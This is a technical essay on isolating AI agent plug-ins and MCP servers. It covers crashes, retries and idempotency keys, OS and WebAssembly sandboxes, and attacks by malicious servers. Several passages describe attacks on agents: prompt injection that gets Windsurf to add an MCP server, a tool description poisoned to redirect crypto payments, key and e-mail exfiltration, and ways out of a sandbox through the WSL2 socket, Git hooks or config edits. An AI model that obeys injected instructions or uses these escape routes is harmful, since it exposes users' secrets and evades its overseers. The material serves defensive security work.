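Neither crash came from a third-party plug-in, although one could have caused the same crashes by making the same mistakes. Plug-ins have also caused failures before running any of their own functions. According to ClawKit (2026), a third-party guide to OpenClaw, a release of the WhatsApp plug-in lacked files that the Gateway expected, which caused a fatal exception. A troubleshooting guide on ClawHub, where OpenClaw users share skills, describes a Gateway that crashed repeatedly because a custom plug-in's manifest lacked a required field. The guide's fix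 was to add the field, which could be empty.

In some of OpenClaw's late-April releases, the Gateway repaired plug-ins' dependencies (the packages they rely on) during start-up and updates. OpenClaw (2026) acknowledged that some installations got stuck repeating these repairs, while Gateways slowed down and channels such as Discord and WhatsApp worked badly. Its documentation now says that when a plug-in fails to load, the Gateway records the failure and continues with the healthy plug-ins. This can only work if the Gateway is able to catch the failure.

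### The same failures in a child process

| Failure | Plug-in inside the host | Plug-in in a child process |
|---|---|---|
| Exception during a call | Host catches it and reports an error | Server catches it and returns an error |
| Error that no code handles | Host usually exits | Server exits and the host loses one connection |
| Crash in native code | Host exits | Server exits and the host loses one connection |
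| Exhausted heap | Host exits | Server exits and the host loses one connection |
| Endless loop | Every conversation stops | Calls to that server get no answer |
| Stray printed text | Usually an extra line in a log | Can corrupt the messages |

A host can detect a crashed child process quickly. When a process ends, the operating system closes the process's end of the message pipes, so the host reaches the end of the input when it next reads. The host can also get an exit code or, on Linux, the number of the signal that ended the process, which helps distinguish an invalid memory access from a normal exit.

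Even with a separate heap, a server that uses up the machine's memory can slow the host or lead the operating system to kill the host. The server therefore also needs a memory limit.

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a host should restart a server that exits unexpectedly. Any calls in progress are lost, but the host can resend them. The host must also renew any subscriptions to notifications.

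A server that lacks a required password might crash every time it starts, so the host should not restart it endlessly. kaged's *ADR-0008* (2026), a design record for an agent host, specifies waits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds between attempts, with later waits capped at 60 seconds. After a set number of consecutive failures, the host disables the plug-in until the operator turns it back on. Agent Plugins' *MCP runtime*, guidance for hosts that load packaged plug-ins, recommends loading the remaining servers when one fails to start.

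Restarting a server doesn't restore what it had in memory. A browser-automation server may lose its open pages and logins. If a shopping server kept its baskets only in memory, they no longer exist after a restart, even though the model still has an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3` in its context. The crash can also interrupt calls from other conversations using the same server.

Running plug-ins in separate processes makes stray output a problem. Suppose a developer leaves a command in an MCP server that prints "Fetching forecast" among the server's messages to the host. If the text is on its own line, the host can discard it as invalid, though a strict host might close the connection. If the print command doesn't end the line, the server's next reply ends up on the same line and the host can't read it. The model may then wait for a forecast that the server has already sent. To prevent this,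 kaged's design gives plug-in authors a separate logging function.

### Timeouts, cancellation and shutdown

A hung server keeps its pipes open, so the host needs a time limit to detect the hang. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends a timeout for every request but lets the host choose the length. Firefox's first limit for frozen plug-ins was too short for some healthy ones. Agent tools vary widely in how long they need, from a second or two for a weather lookup to perhaps half an hour for a tool that tests a large program.

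A server can send progress notifications during a long call, and the host may reset its timeout each time one arrives. The host should still enforce a maximum total time, because a faulty server could report progress forever. Before July 2026 a host could also send a `ping` to check that a server was responding, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists `ping` as removed in the new version.

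When a request times out, the host should cancel it and stop waiting. Over stdio, the host sends a cancellation message with the request's `id`, and over HTTP it closes the response stream. The server should then stop work, but it may ignore the cancellation if it has already finished or can't cancel the operation. A server stuck in an endless loop might never read the cancellation message.

The host's remaining option is to end the process. If the server doesn't exit when its standard input closes, a host on Linux or macOS typically sends the signal SIGTERM, which lets the server clean up first, and then SIGKILL, which the server can't block or ignore. Windows has equivalent ways to force a process to end.

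### Replacing a plug-in while OpenClaw runs

A developer who has fixed an in-process plug-in may want to load the new version without interrupting every conversation. OpenClaw has a command for this, `openclaw plugins reload`, which works roughly as follows:

1. The Gateway holds back new agent runs and waits for work that uses the old version to finish. It waits up to 60 seconds, or ten minutes if the user adds `--wait`.
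2. If the work doesn't finish in time, the reload fails and the old version keeps running. The Gateway does not cancel the unfinished work.
3. Otherwise, the Gateway stops the plug-in's background services and message channels and lets it clean up. The new version can't take over the plug-in's resources until the cleanup succeeds.
4. The Gateway runs the new version's start-up code and its `register` function, neither of which it can interrupt, and then makes the new version available. If this step fails, the Gateway tries to restore the old version.

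A single long agent turn can use up the 60 seconds. OpenClaw's *Plugin runtime helpers* describes an option, `turnHandover`, that lets a turn pause at its next model step and continue with the new version. The reload then usually takes seconds. Every plug-in being replaced must declare the option, and none may keep anything in memory that a later call in the same turn needs. The handover can't happen until any running tool call returns.

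Reloading can't fix a hung plug-in. If a tool call never returns, the reload times out and leaves the old version in place. If the plug-in is blocking the Gateway's main thread, the Gateway can't respond to the reload request. In either case, the user has to restart the Gateway.

A successful reload also leaves old code in memory. Node.js keeps modules it has already run until the process exits, and compiled libraries stay loaded too. A developer who reloads a plug-in 50 times in a day may end up with 50 versions of its code in memory.

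If the plug-in runs in a child process, the host can stop that process and start the new version in another. The operating system reclaims the old process's memory and closes its files and connections, even if the plug-in is stuck. The system can't repair a file that the plug-in had only half written, so the host should still let a healthy plug-in finish its work before stopping it.

Some plug-ins need in-process access despite these difficulties. kaged's designers first rejected in-process plug-ins because "a plugin bug is a daemon crash" (the daemon is the host). Four days later they made an exception for trusted plug-ins that hook into logins and the host's start-up. Replacing those hooks with messages would have required sending the host's private state to another process.

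### A refund that happens twice

When Flash crashed in Firefox, the browser displayed a notice and the user decided whether to reload the page. In an agent, the language model usually receives the error and may call the tool again by itself. Trying again is harmless for a weather lookup, but it may not be for a payment:

1. A user asks the agent to refund a customer $40.
2. The model calls a refund tool, and the plug-in sends the request to a payment service.
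3. The service pays the customer.
4. The plug-in crashes before it can reply.
5. The host restarts the plug-in and tells the model that the call failed.
6. The model calls the tool again, and the service pays another $40.

The mistake is in step 5, because a missing reply doesn't show whether the first refund went through. *Why MCP actions aren't as safe as you think* (Munjal, 2026) makes the same point about timeouts. The first refund may go through after the host stops waiting. In that case, the payment service has made two refunds but the agent has recorded only one, and any later step that depends on the account balance starts from the wrong figure. Cancelling the call doesn't rule this out, since the payment may finish before the cancellation arrives. A host could at least tell the model that the outcome is unknown.

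Other parts of an agent retry requests as well as the model. *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Never Sent* (tianpan.co, 2026) lists the HTTP client, the agent framework and the software that coordinates the agent's steps, which all retry independently. If each makes up to three attempts, one decision by the model can produce 27 payment requests. Munjal recommends making a single layer responsible for retries.

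Moving the refund tool into the host's process wouldn't prevent duplicate refunds. A crash would also stop the host, and when the agent resumed the conversation, it might find a refund request with no result. With a separate process, the host keeps running and can identify the unanswered call, so it can check whether the refund went through before retrying. But it can also retry within a second, before anyone notices the problem. When OpenClaw hands over a chat reply during a reload, it does not resend a message that may already have reached the messaging service.

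### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. Setting the number of items in a basket to 7 is idempotent, while adding one item is not. A refund isn't naturally idempotent either, but an idempotency key can make it safe to repeat.

The key is a unique identifier, such as a long random number, that the caller creates before the first attempt and sends again with every retry. The server stores the key with the result of the refund. If another request arrives with the same key, the server returns the stored result without paying again.

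The server must save the payment and the key in one database transaction, so that a crash leaves both or neither. If it paid first and saved the key afterwards, a crash between the two would allow a second payment. A plug-in that uses an outside payment service can't include the service's payment in its own transaction, so it should pass the key to the service.

Ripple's *Idempotency*, documentation from a payments company, shows how such a service handles repeated keys. If the first request succeeded, the service returns the saved response. If the first request is still in progress, the service rejects the duplicate with a message to try again later. If the first request failed, the service deletes the key so that the caller can safely retry. The service also rejects a request that reuses a key with different contents. The key is optional, and the service treats any request without one as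 new.

tianpan.co's *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Forgot to Send* (2026) argues that the code between the model and the tool should create the key, because the model can't see how a call failed. But this code must also recognise when the model is retrying. In *MCP Idempotency Demo*, the host's library generates a random key for each tool call and reuses it if the call times out. If the model receives an error and makes a fresh call, that call gets a new key and the customer may receive a second refund.

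A key based on the refund's own details could cover both cases. The return or complaint number would work better than the customer's name and the amount, as long as the model copies it correctly each time. A customer may be owed two separate refunds of $40, and if the key used only the name and amount, the service would refuse the second.

MCP has no standard field for the idempotency key. MarlzRana's *wip* (2026), a draft change to an MCP library, would have added one, but a reviewer closed it in March because the specification had to change first. The list of changes for the specification's July version does not include such a field. According to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, MCP does not directly enforce idempotency, and developers may implement it badly or overlook it.

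An MCP server can label a tool as idempotent with `idempotentHint`, but the protocol doesn't check whether the label is true. Munjal describes a tool called `ensure_user`, which sounds safe to repeat but also replaced the user's access key on every call. Three retries locked out three other programs that relied on the key. If a tool doesn't support idempotency keys, the host can check whether an action such as a refund went through before allowing another attempt, or ask the user to confirm.

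## How much does a separate process limit a malicious plug-in?

A host can contain a plug-in's crash by keeping the plug-in out of the host's memory. A malicious plug-in may not need access to that memory, because much of what it could steal is on the user's disk.

Suppose the developer of get_weather wants the user's private SSH key. The plug-in returns accurate forecasts, so it attracts no suspicion, but it also tries to read the key file and send the contents to the developer's server. Its chances of stealing the key depend on whether it runs inside the host, in a plain child process under the user's account, or in a child process that the operating system restricts.

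### What malicious code can reach

| Target | In-process | Plain child process, same user | Restricted process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's memory and the keys in it | Yes | Only with debugging access | No |
| Environment variables | All of the host's | Those the host passes on, and often the rest | Those the host passes on |
| The user's files | Yes | Yes | Only the folders granted |
| Network | Yes | Yes | Only the destinations granted |
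| The user's other processes | Can stop them, and sometimes inspect them | The same | Normally none outside the sandbox |
| The host's program files and settings | Any that the user can change | The same | None, unless a granted folder contains them |

Moving get_weather into a plain child process does not stop it from stealing the SSH key. The plug-in still runs under the user's account, so the code that steals the key works without changes.

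A plug-in in a separate process cannot directly read the host's memory. This protects secrets that exist only there, such as the seed phrases that the attacker's code copied just after the Trust Wallet extension decrypted them. But many of an agent's secrets are also on disk. If the host reads its model provider's key from a settings file, the plug-in can open the same file. Keychain, the macOS password store, offers more protection than a plain file because it can restrict a password to one program. A separate plug-in may then trigger a warning that code inside that program would not.

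Environment variables are named values that a process receives when it starts, and developers often use them to supply keys. A child process normally inherits a copy of its parent's variables, but the host can pass on the weather service's key and leave out the e-mail password. On Linux, the plug-in can normally still read the password if it was in the host's starting environment, because the kernel makes that environment available as a file that the user's other processes can read. This works even under the setting that stops a plug-in from attaching to its host as a debugger.

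A plug-in that can change the host's program files can also get around the memory barrier. Many agent hosts are JavaScript or Python programs installed in the user's own folders. The plug-in can add a few lines to one of those files so that the host runs the attacker's code in-process the next time it starts. If an administrator installed the host where the user can't change it, the plug-in may still be able to edit the host's settings or the user's shell start-up file.

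Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* notes that a malicious server can already run any code once the host has started it, and that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". The project doesn't treat a local server's ability to crash or hang its host as a vulnerability, and it leaves restricting servers to whoever deploys them. OpenClaw similarly treats its in-process plug-ins as trusted code.

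### OX Security and the stdio transport

In April 2026 OX Security, a software-security company, described the stdio transport as a critical flaw in MCP. To start a local server, a host gives a command to an MCP library, which runs it. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* pointed out that the library runs any command. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the library reports an error only after running it.

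This gives users no new power over their own computers, where they can run any command anyway. It becomes dangerous when a stranger can choose the command, and OX found several products in which that was possible:

- Letta AI, an online platform for building agents, let users add only remote MCP servers through its web page, but the software behind the page also accepted stdio servers. OX altered a request on its way to Letta and ran commands on the company's production machines.
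- LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, gave a session token to any visitor, who could then add an MCP server with any command. OX found more than 915 copies of LangFlow open to the internet.
- Flowise, another tool for building agents, accepted only certain commands. One of them was `npx`, which runs JavaScript packages, and its `-c` option runs whatever other command follows it.
- Windsurf, a code editor, let its agent edit the file that lists MCP servers. A malicious web page could use prompt injection to add an entry, and Windsurf ran the new command without asking the user.

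According to OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, other code editors had a similar weakness but required at least one action by the user, such as approving a change to the file.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* used the figures in its title to show the scale of the problem. The number of downloads is a poor measure of the danger because it includes copies of the libraries in programs that never let a stranger choose a command. The 200,000 servers are an upper estimate, and OX counted just over 7,000 publicly accessible servers. The strongest evidence of the danger is that OX ran commands on six live platforms.

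OX Security asked Anthropic, which created MCP, to change the libraries so that developers could either give users a fixed list of commands or set an option named `allow_unsafe_command_execution` to acknowledge the risk. Anthropic declined and, according to OX, described the behaviour as "expected". flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes a longer reply, in which Anthropic said the behaviour was an explicit part of how stdio servers work and the design "does represent a secure default". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that the "secure default" wording comes from OX and that Anthropic had issued no public statement of its own.

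Several other companies and projects also rejected the reports. Some said their products were meant to let users run code, and others said developers were responsible for checking the input. A third group ran the commands in a sandbox. OX Security agreed that a sandbox could protect other users' data, but noted that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic.

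Anthropic reasonably argues that a function for starting programs must be able to start programs. A fixed list of commands is also weaker than it sounds. Flowise already had one, and a list that permits `npx` permits any package `npx` can download. But putting "unsafe" in a parameter's name would have been easy, and it might have prompted some developers to ask who could supply the command. MCP's own guidance falls between the two positions. Model Context Protocol says that stdio is "not inherently vulnerable", but warns that if a service starts servers on request, an attacker may be able to use a flaw in a web page to take control of the whole machine. It recommends that such services sandbox the servers they start.

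The process boundary mattered little in these attacks because the attacker chose which program ran in the separate process. OpenClaw had an equivalent problem with in-process code when it automatically loaded plug-ins from a downloaded repository.

Remote servers can exploit careless handling of commands too. MCPowered's *MCP security best practices* describes a flaw in mcp-remote, a local program that connects hosts to remote MCP servers. A server can supply a web address for the host to open so that the user can log in. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 of mcp-remote passed this address to the operating system's shell, so a malicious server could send an address containing a command, which the shell would run on the user's computer.

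### How an operating system restricts a process

A useful sandbox for get_weather would let it read its own program files and contact the weather service, and do little else. The sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out files such as SSH keys. If the sandbox restricts only the network, the agent could use its file access to escape and reach the network, for example by altering a program that the user later runs outside the sandbox.

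Operating systems have several ways to impose such limits.

| Mechanism | What it can restrict | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Linux namespaces | Which files, networks and processes the plug-in can see | The Linux kernel, which the plug-in shares with the host |
| Container, such as Docker's | The same, plus memory and processor use | The shared kernel and the container software |
| System-call filter | Which requests the plug-in can make to the kernel | The kernel's handling of the requests it allows |
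| macOS sandbox profile | Files, network and other resources, by rule | The macOS kernel |
| Small virtual machine | Everything the host doesn't share with it | The software that runs the virtual machine, and the processor |

A namespace gives a process its own version of part of the system. In a mount namespace, the plug-in can reach only the folders someone has placed there, which may not include the one holding the SSH key. In a network namespace, it may have no outside connection. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sets up namespaces on Linux with a program called bubblewrap. A second program, socat, relays network traffic to a proxy outside the sandbox, and the proxy checks whether the user has allowed each domain. A container combines namespaces with limits on memory and processor use, and usually comes with its own program files.

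A program makes a system call to open a file or start another program. Linux's seccomp can check each call's type and numerical arguments before the kernel carries it out. But a file name reaches the kernel as a pointer, which a seccomp filter can't follow. The filter can therefore stop the plug-in from opening any more files, but it can't block access to only the SSH key. For this reason, developers usually combine seccomp with namespaces.

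A filter can close gaps that namespaces leave. On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox runs inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs on Windows. To start a Windows program from a Linux one, WSL2 sends the request to Windows through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command could use that socket to start PowerShell outside the sandbox unless the optional seccomp filter blocks it.

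macOS instead checks a process's actions against a profile, a list of rules, using a system called Seatbelt. Anthropic offers a tool called the sandbox runtime that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and it doesn't protect exactly the same files on both. For example, the runtime stops a sandboxed program from adding Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when the user works with a code repository. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that macOS applies this rule at the moment of writing, so it also covers repositories the program creates later. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of protected files once, at launch. A malicious plug-in could create a new repository after that and put a hook in it for the user to trigger.

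A plug-in can escape a namespace, a container or a system-call filter by exploiting a bug in the kernel it shares with the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the same bug would give the attacker control only of the virtual machine. Breaking out would take a second bug, in the software that runs the virtual machine, or a hardware flaw like those browser makers had to deal with after Spectre. Firecracker runs small virtual machines designed to start quickly. A virtual machine doesn't protect a folder that the host shares with it. If the folder is writable, the plug-in can alter its contents.

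### What agent hosts restrict by default

Several leading agent products now include a sandbox, but it is mostly meant to control commands that the language model writes. By default, it often does not cover third-party code.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default. According to Anthropic, when turned on it covers shell commands and the processes they start, but local MCP servers still run with the user's full access. Sandboxed shell commands can also read the rest of the home folder unless the user adds a rule to block this. If a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has configured it to exit.

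Users can also restrict the servers by running all of Claude Code inside the sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine. This protects the rest of the computer, but the host and its plug-ins then share the same restrictions. For instance, Claude Code needs to write to its own configuration folder, so a malicious server can probably write there too. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed session with this access could add hooks or MCP servers that run without a sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code. The sandbox runtime can also wrap a single MCP server, which avoids this problem because each server can have its own rules.

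Visual Studio Code has been able to sandbox individual servers since version 1.112, released on 18 March 2026, according to awesome-ai-radar's *VS Code 1.112 Ships MCP Server Sandboxing and Expanded Agent Autonomy*. Sandboxing works for local stdio servers on macOS and Linux, but VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* shows that the user has to enable it for each server by setting `sandboxEnabled` to true.

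According to VS Code's *Extending agents with MCP servers*, the editor instead asks the user to approve each tool call by default. This can stop the model from sending an unwanted e-mail, but it doesn't stop a malicious server, which starts running code as soon as the editor launches it. The server may already have stolen the SSH key by the time the user sees a request to look up the weather in San Francisco.

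OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a sandbox for commands that the model generates, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. An addition to the README for Codex's command-line version explained that calls to trusted MCP tools deliberately ran outside this sandbox. OpenAI's reasons were that the user had chosen to trust these tools and that the tools often needed to connect to outside services such as databases and issue trackers.

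Docker Sandboxes, which runs the agent in a small virtual machine, has a similar exception. Docker's *MCP gateway* states that local stdio servers run on the host, outside the virtual machine. If a user registers a server as an ordinary command, that third-party code runs directly on the user's computer and is less isolated than the agent that calls it.

### AgentBound's permissions

AgentBound, whose start-up times Bühler and colleagues measured, gives each MCP server its own restrictions. Its design borrows from Android, where an app must declare which parts of the phone it uses.

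Each server comes with a manifest that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files, contacting the network or using the clipboard. When the agent starts the server, the user narrows these permissions, for example to one project folder or a single web address. If the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't include, AgentBound stops the launch.

The server then runs in a Docker container that starts with no privileges. AgentBound makes the approved folders visible inside the container, sets only the approved environment variables, and configures a firewall:

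1. The container downloads and installs the server's package.
2. AgentBound looks up the numerical internet address of each approved website.
3. The firewall allows outgoing connections to those addresses and blocks all others.

The network is open during step 1, so a malicious package could run a script while it installs and send data out before the firewall is ready. The script would still be inside the container, but it might read the folders the user had approved. The firewall also identifies sites by numerical address, and large hosting companies often put many websites behind the same address. An attacker whose site shared an address with an approved site could therefore receive data too.

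Bühler and colleagues first tested AgentBound with a server they had written to steal an SSH key, much like the malicious get_weather:

| Test | What the server could do with the key |
|---|---|
| No sandbox | Read it and send it out |
| Network blocked | Read it but not send it out |
| Files and network restricted | Nothing, because it couldn't open the file |

The key can still leak in the middle case, because a server with no network connection can put the key in its tool result, and the model may then pass it to another tool that sends it out.

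The researchers also tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. In one, an altered Google Maps server, the function that looks up details of a place contained lists of numbers, beginning 51, 53, 46. These are character codes for "35.", the start of an internet address that the function used in place of `maps.googleapis.com`. A person skimming the code, or a scanner searching for suspicious addresses, could easily miss it. AgentBound blocked the connection, regardless of how the code disguised the address, because its firewall allowed only Google's server.

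AgentBound did not stop a database injection in a server for the messaging service WeChat. In this kind of attack, the server might build a database command by inserting a name that someone has typed. If the "name" contains a command of its own, the database runs that too, and the attacker may be able to read or change other people's records. The WeChat server needs its database, so AgentBound has to let the server send commands there, and AgentBound can't tell a harmful command from a normal one.

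AgentBound stopped the attacks by eight of the 14 servers and failed against five. The remaining server combined several attacks, and AgentBound stopped only some of them. One of the failures was a case of tool poisoning, in which the description of a server that tells the time contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments.

These tests assumed that the permissions were right to begin with. For the four servers from the first collection, including the Google Maps one, the researchers generated manifests from the original, harmless versions. They wrote the other manifests by hand, and a tester approved the specific access. In normal use, the server's author would supply the manifest, as with a Chrome extension's permission list, so a malicious author could request more access. A user installing the server for the first time would have nothing to compare the request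 with.

### What popular servers need

To find out what access real servers need, Bühler and colleagues selected the 300 with the most GitHub stars from a directory of about 6,000 MCP servers. They downloaded 296 usable ones, and a language model wrote a manifest for each from its code and documentation.

| Access | Share of the 296 servers |
|---|---|
| Outgoing network connections | 83.1% |
| Reading environment variables | 79.6% |
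| Reading files | 74.1% |
| Writing files | 49.3% |

The manifests seem fairly accurate. Two of the researchers wrote their own for 48 of the servers, and these agreed with the model's on 96.5 percent of the individual permissions. The researchers also contacted the developers of 96 servers, but most didn't respond. Seventeen accepted their manifest and four rejected it, so the paper's figure of 80.9 percent judged correct is based on few replies.

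If 83.1 percent of the servers need the network and 74.1 percent need to read files, at least 57 percent must need both. Similarly, at least 62 percent must need both the network and environment variables, where many servers get their passwords and keys. Stealing files or credentials requires these same combinations, so a host can't block them for all servers without disabling more than half of the most popular ones.

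Narrower permissions help a great deal. If a server that summarises documents is allowed to read only one folder instead of the whole disk, it cannot reach the SSH key. One developer told the researchers that their own server should be able to read only the environment variables it used. But a malicious server can still steal whatever is in the approved folder if it has a way to send the data out.

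An approved website can itself be that destination. If a server works with GitHub, the firewall has to let it connect to GitHub, where the attacker can also have an account. The server could upload the user's private code to the attacker's repository, and a firewall or proxy that checks only domains could not distinguish this from ordinary use. Blocking the upload would require checking which account or repository each request was for.

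### Hidden copies of e-mail

In September 2025 investigators found a malicious MCP server that stole data in this way. It connected agents to Postmark, a service that companies use to send e-mail. According to Glasp, the package's maintainer had added code that silently sent the attacker a blind copy of every message. A message's other recipients can't see blind copies. Koi Security investigated and found the code in several versions of the package.

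Suppose a user asks an agent to e-mail a customer a password-reset link. The model calls the server's tool with the customer's address and the text, and the server adds the attacker's address before passing the message to Postmark. The attacker gets the link at the same time as the customer.

None of the arrangements for local code would have stopped this:

- **In-process:** The plug-in could have copied the e-mails and also read the host's memory and the user's files.
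- **Plain child process:** It could have copied the e-mails and read the user's files. Secrets that existed only in the host's memory would have been safer.
- **Restricted process:** With access only to Postmark's website and the user's Postmark key, it could still have copied every e-mail. Postmark itself would have delivered the copies, so the plug-in had no need to contact a forbidden address.

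A sandbox would still have been worthwhile. A maintainer willing to steal e-mails might have taken SSH keys in the next version, and the sandbox would have prevented that. Running the server remotely would also have kept it away from the user's files, but its operator would have received every e-mail as part of the service.

Asking the user to approve each call wouldn't have helped either, because the server added the extra address after it received the call. The approval window would have shown only the customer's address.

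To stop the copying, a program outside the plug-in would have had to compare the outgoing message with the approved call. For example, a proxy could hold the Postmark key and refuse to send any message with a recipient that the call didn't mention. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, a proxy does part of this for GitHub. According to Anthropic, it keeps the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox and gives the code inside narrower credentials. An e-mail proxy would also need to read each message, and somebody would have to write separate rules for every service a plug-in uses.

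## Can a plug-in be confined inside the host process?

When a malicious weather plug-in runs in a restricted process, the restrictions provide most of the protection for the user's SSH key, and the separate process adds little without them. Several techniques also let a host restrict a plug-in inside the host's own process, by limiting the memory addresses and functions that the plug-in's code can use.

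### Masking an address

*Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) described a way to load an extension into a program without letting it overwrite the program's memory. One of its examples was Quark XPress, a desktop publishing program whose third-party extensions could corrupt its data. Users couldn't tell whose code had failed, so the whole program seemed unreliable.

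Software fault isolation gives the extension a block of memory whose addresses all start with the same bits. The compiler adds two instructions before any write whose destination it can't check in advance. The first clears the starting bits of the destination address, and the second sets them to those of the extension's block.

Suppose addresses have eight bits and the extension owns addresses 80 to 95, which all start with 0101. A bug makes it try to write to address 42, which belongs to the host.

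| Step | Address in binary | In decimal |
|---|---|---|
| The extension's intended destination | 0010 1010 | 42 |
| After the first instruction | 0000 1010 | 10 |
| After the second instruction | 0101 1010 | 90 |

The write goes to address 90, where it may damage the extension's own data but not the host's. A correct write to address 90 goes through the same steps and stays at 90.

A malicious extension might jump past the two added instructions, straight to the write, but it still can't write outside its block. The write takes its address from a register, a small storage slot in the processor, that only the added instructions can change, so the register always holds an address in the block. The compiler treats jumps the same way, so the extension can enter the host's code only at points the host has provided. A verifier checks all this when the host loads the extension. If the extension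 asks the operating system to delete a file, the request goes to trusted code that decides whether to allow it.

The basic method doesn't restrict reads, so a weather plug-in couldn't change a password in the host's memory but could copy it. Restricting reads as well raised the average slowdown of the confined code from 4.3 to 21.8 percent on one of the two test machines. But a call into the confined code took only 1.1 microseconds on that machine, while sending one byte to another process and back took about 205.

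This made a large difference to POSTGRES, a database that runs functions written by its users. One query called such functions 121,986 times. Software fault isolation slowed it by 1.8 percent, and Wahbe and colleagues estimated that separate processes would have slowed it by 38.6 percent. They expressed the trade-off as a formula, here with simpler letters:

*saving* = (1 − *r*)*X* − *hE*

- *X* is the share of running time that a program with separate processes spends crossing between them.
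- *r* is the time of an in-process crossing divided by the time of a crossing between processes.
- *E* is the share of time spent in the extension's own code.
- *h* is the slowdown of that code.

In the agent session with forty tool calls, *X* was about 0.06 percent, so the saving can't exceed that. If the plug-ins' own computing takes 1 percent of the session and the confined code runs 21.8 percent slower, the session gets about 0.2 percent longer. Confining ordinary tools in-process is therefore worthwhile only for reasons other than speed, such as lower memory use or more precise control over what each tool can do.

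### How WebAssembly confines a plug-in

WebAssembly restricts reads as well as writes. A developer compiles the plug-in to WebAssembly, and a runtime in the host translates the WebAssembly into machine code. The plug-in gets a block of memory whose addresses start at zero, and the runtime adds the block's real starting address to every address the plug-in reads or writes. If the block starts at 5,000,000, the plug-in's address 42 refers to 5,000,042, and the plug-in cannot refer to the host's address 42.

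*Segue & ColorGuard* (Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2022) explains that unmapped regions, which have no memory behind them, catch accesses outside the plug-in's block of memory. Such an access causes an error that stops the plug-in, whereas masking would let it continue with damaged data.

A WebAssembly program also has no instruction for opening a file or contacting a website. It lists the outside functions it needs, and the host decides which to supply. If the host gives get_weather a function for fetching forecasts but none for reading files, the plug-in can't open the SSH key. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of such functions, and a host can use it to limit a program's file access to chosen folders.

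The functions a host provides to a plug-in have to enforce their own limits, because confining the plug-in's memory doesn't restrict what those functions do for it. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) lists a failure to enforce such limits in Wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly runtime, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10.

Basic WebAssembly functions can exchange only numbers, so a host and a plug-in need a shared convention for representing text. The newer Component Model adds types such as text and lists. According to *Write Once, Instrument Anywhere* (Gilbert, Miller and colleagues, 2026), components share no memory, and the runtime copies data between them. If a component fails during an ordinary call, the caller detects the failure at once and its memory is intact, whereas a message between processes can get lost.

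### What Firefox checks in a library's answers

A confined plug-in can still harm the host by returning data that the host handles carelessly. Firefox's developers faced this problem when they confined some third-party libraries that the browser uses to process web content. A malicious sound file, for example, might take control of an audio library and then of the whole process displaying the page.

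Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) explains why separate processes were unsuitable for many of these libraries. Each process uses a fixed amount of extra memory, and developers have to rewrite the surrounding code so that it doesn't stop while waiting for an answer. Mozilla wrote that "nobody would seriously consider" this for something like the browser's XML parser. Instead, it used a system called RLBox in Firefox 95 and 96 to confine five libraries that handle fonts, spelling, Ogg media files and XML. Mozilla compiles each library to WebAssembly, translates the result into C and compiles that with the rest of Firefox.

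*Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen et al., 2020) describes how RLBox treats the data a library passes to Firefox. For example, a library decoding a JPEG image can pass Firefox a number of bytes to skip. A hijacked library could pass a number larger than the remaining data, and Firefox might then access memory beyond the end of the image.

RLBox marks every value from the library as "tainted". If Firefox's code uses a tainted number to make a decision, it won't compile until a developer adds a check, in this case that the number isn't larger than the remaining data. RLBox also provides three other protections:

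- It checks automatically that any pointer from the library refers to the library's own memory.
- If the library could change a value after Firefox checks it, RLBox makes the developer copy the value into Firefox's memory first.
- The library can call only those Firefox functions that a developer has registered for it.

Developers needed 35 different checks, typically two to four lines each, for six media and compression libraries. Confining a library took a little over two days on average. RLBox can find the places that need a check, but it can't verify that the developer's check is correct.

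The team measured performance in a research version of Firefox that used Native Client, an older Google sandbox, instead of WebAssembly. They compared it with one that ran the libraries in separate processes.

| Measurement | No confinement | In-process sandbox | Separate process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty function call | 0.02 microseconds | 0.22 microseconds | 0.47 or 7.4 microseconds |
| Increase in page-loading time | None | 3% | 13% |
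| Increase in peak memory | None | 25% | 18% |

A call to a separate process took 0.47 microseconds if the process kept checking for messages, which occupies a processor core, and 7.4 microseconds if it slept between calls. The 13 percent increase in page-loading time came from a version that reserved a core for the libraries. With sleeping processes and no reserved core, the increase was 167 percent. The in-process sandboxes increased peak memory more than separate processes did, but Firefox could discard them after decoding the page's images and other media.

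An agent plug-in that returns a line of text needs few checks of this kind. A plug-in that hooks into the host's live objects would need many more, and each additional check could contain a mistake.

### JavaScript isolates and improvised sandboxes

JavaScript programs don't use memory addresses directly, so a JavaScript engine can confine code without masking them. V8, the engine in Chrome and Node.js, can run several isolates in one process, each with its own heap. Code in one isolate can't refer to an object in another. Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, runs many customers' programs in one process this way.

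An isolate can still call any function the host gives it. Node.js runs each worker thread in a separate isolate, but normally gives it the functions for opening files and starting programs. A plug-in in a worker thread therefore can't directly change the main program's objects, but it can still read the SSH key.

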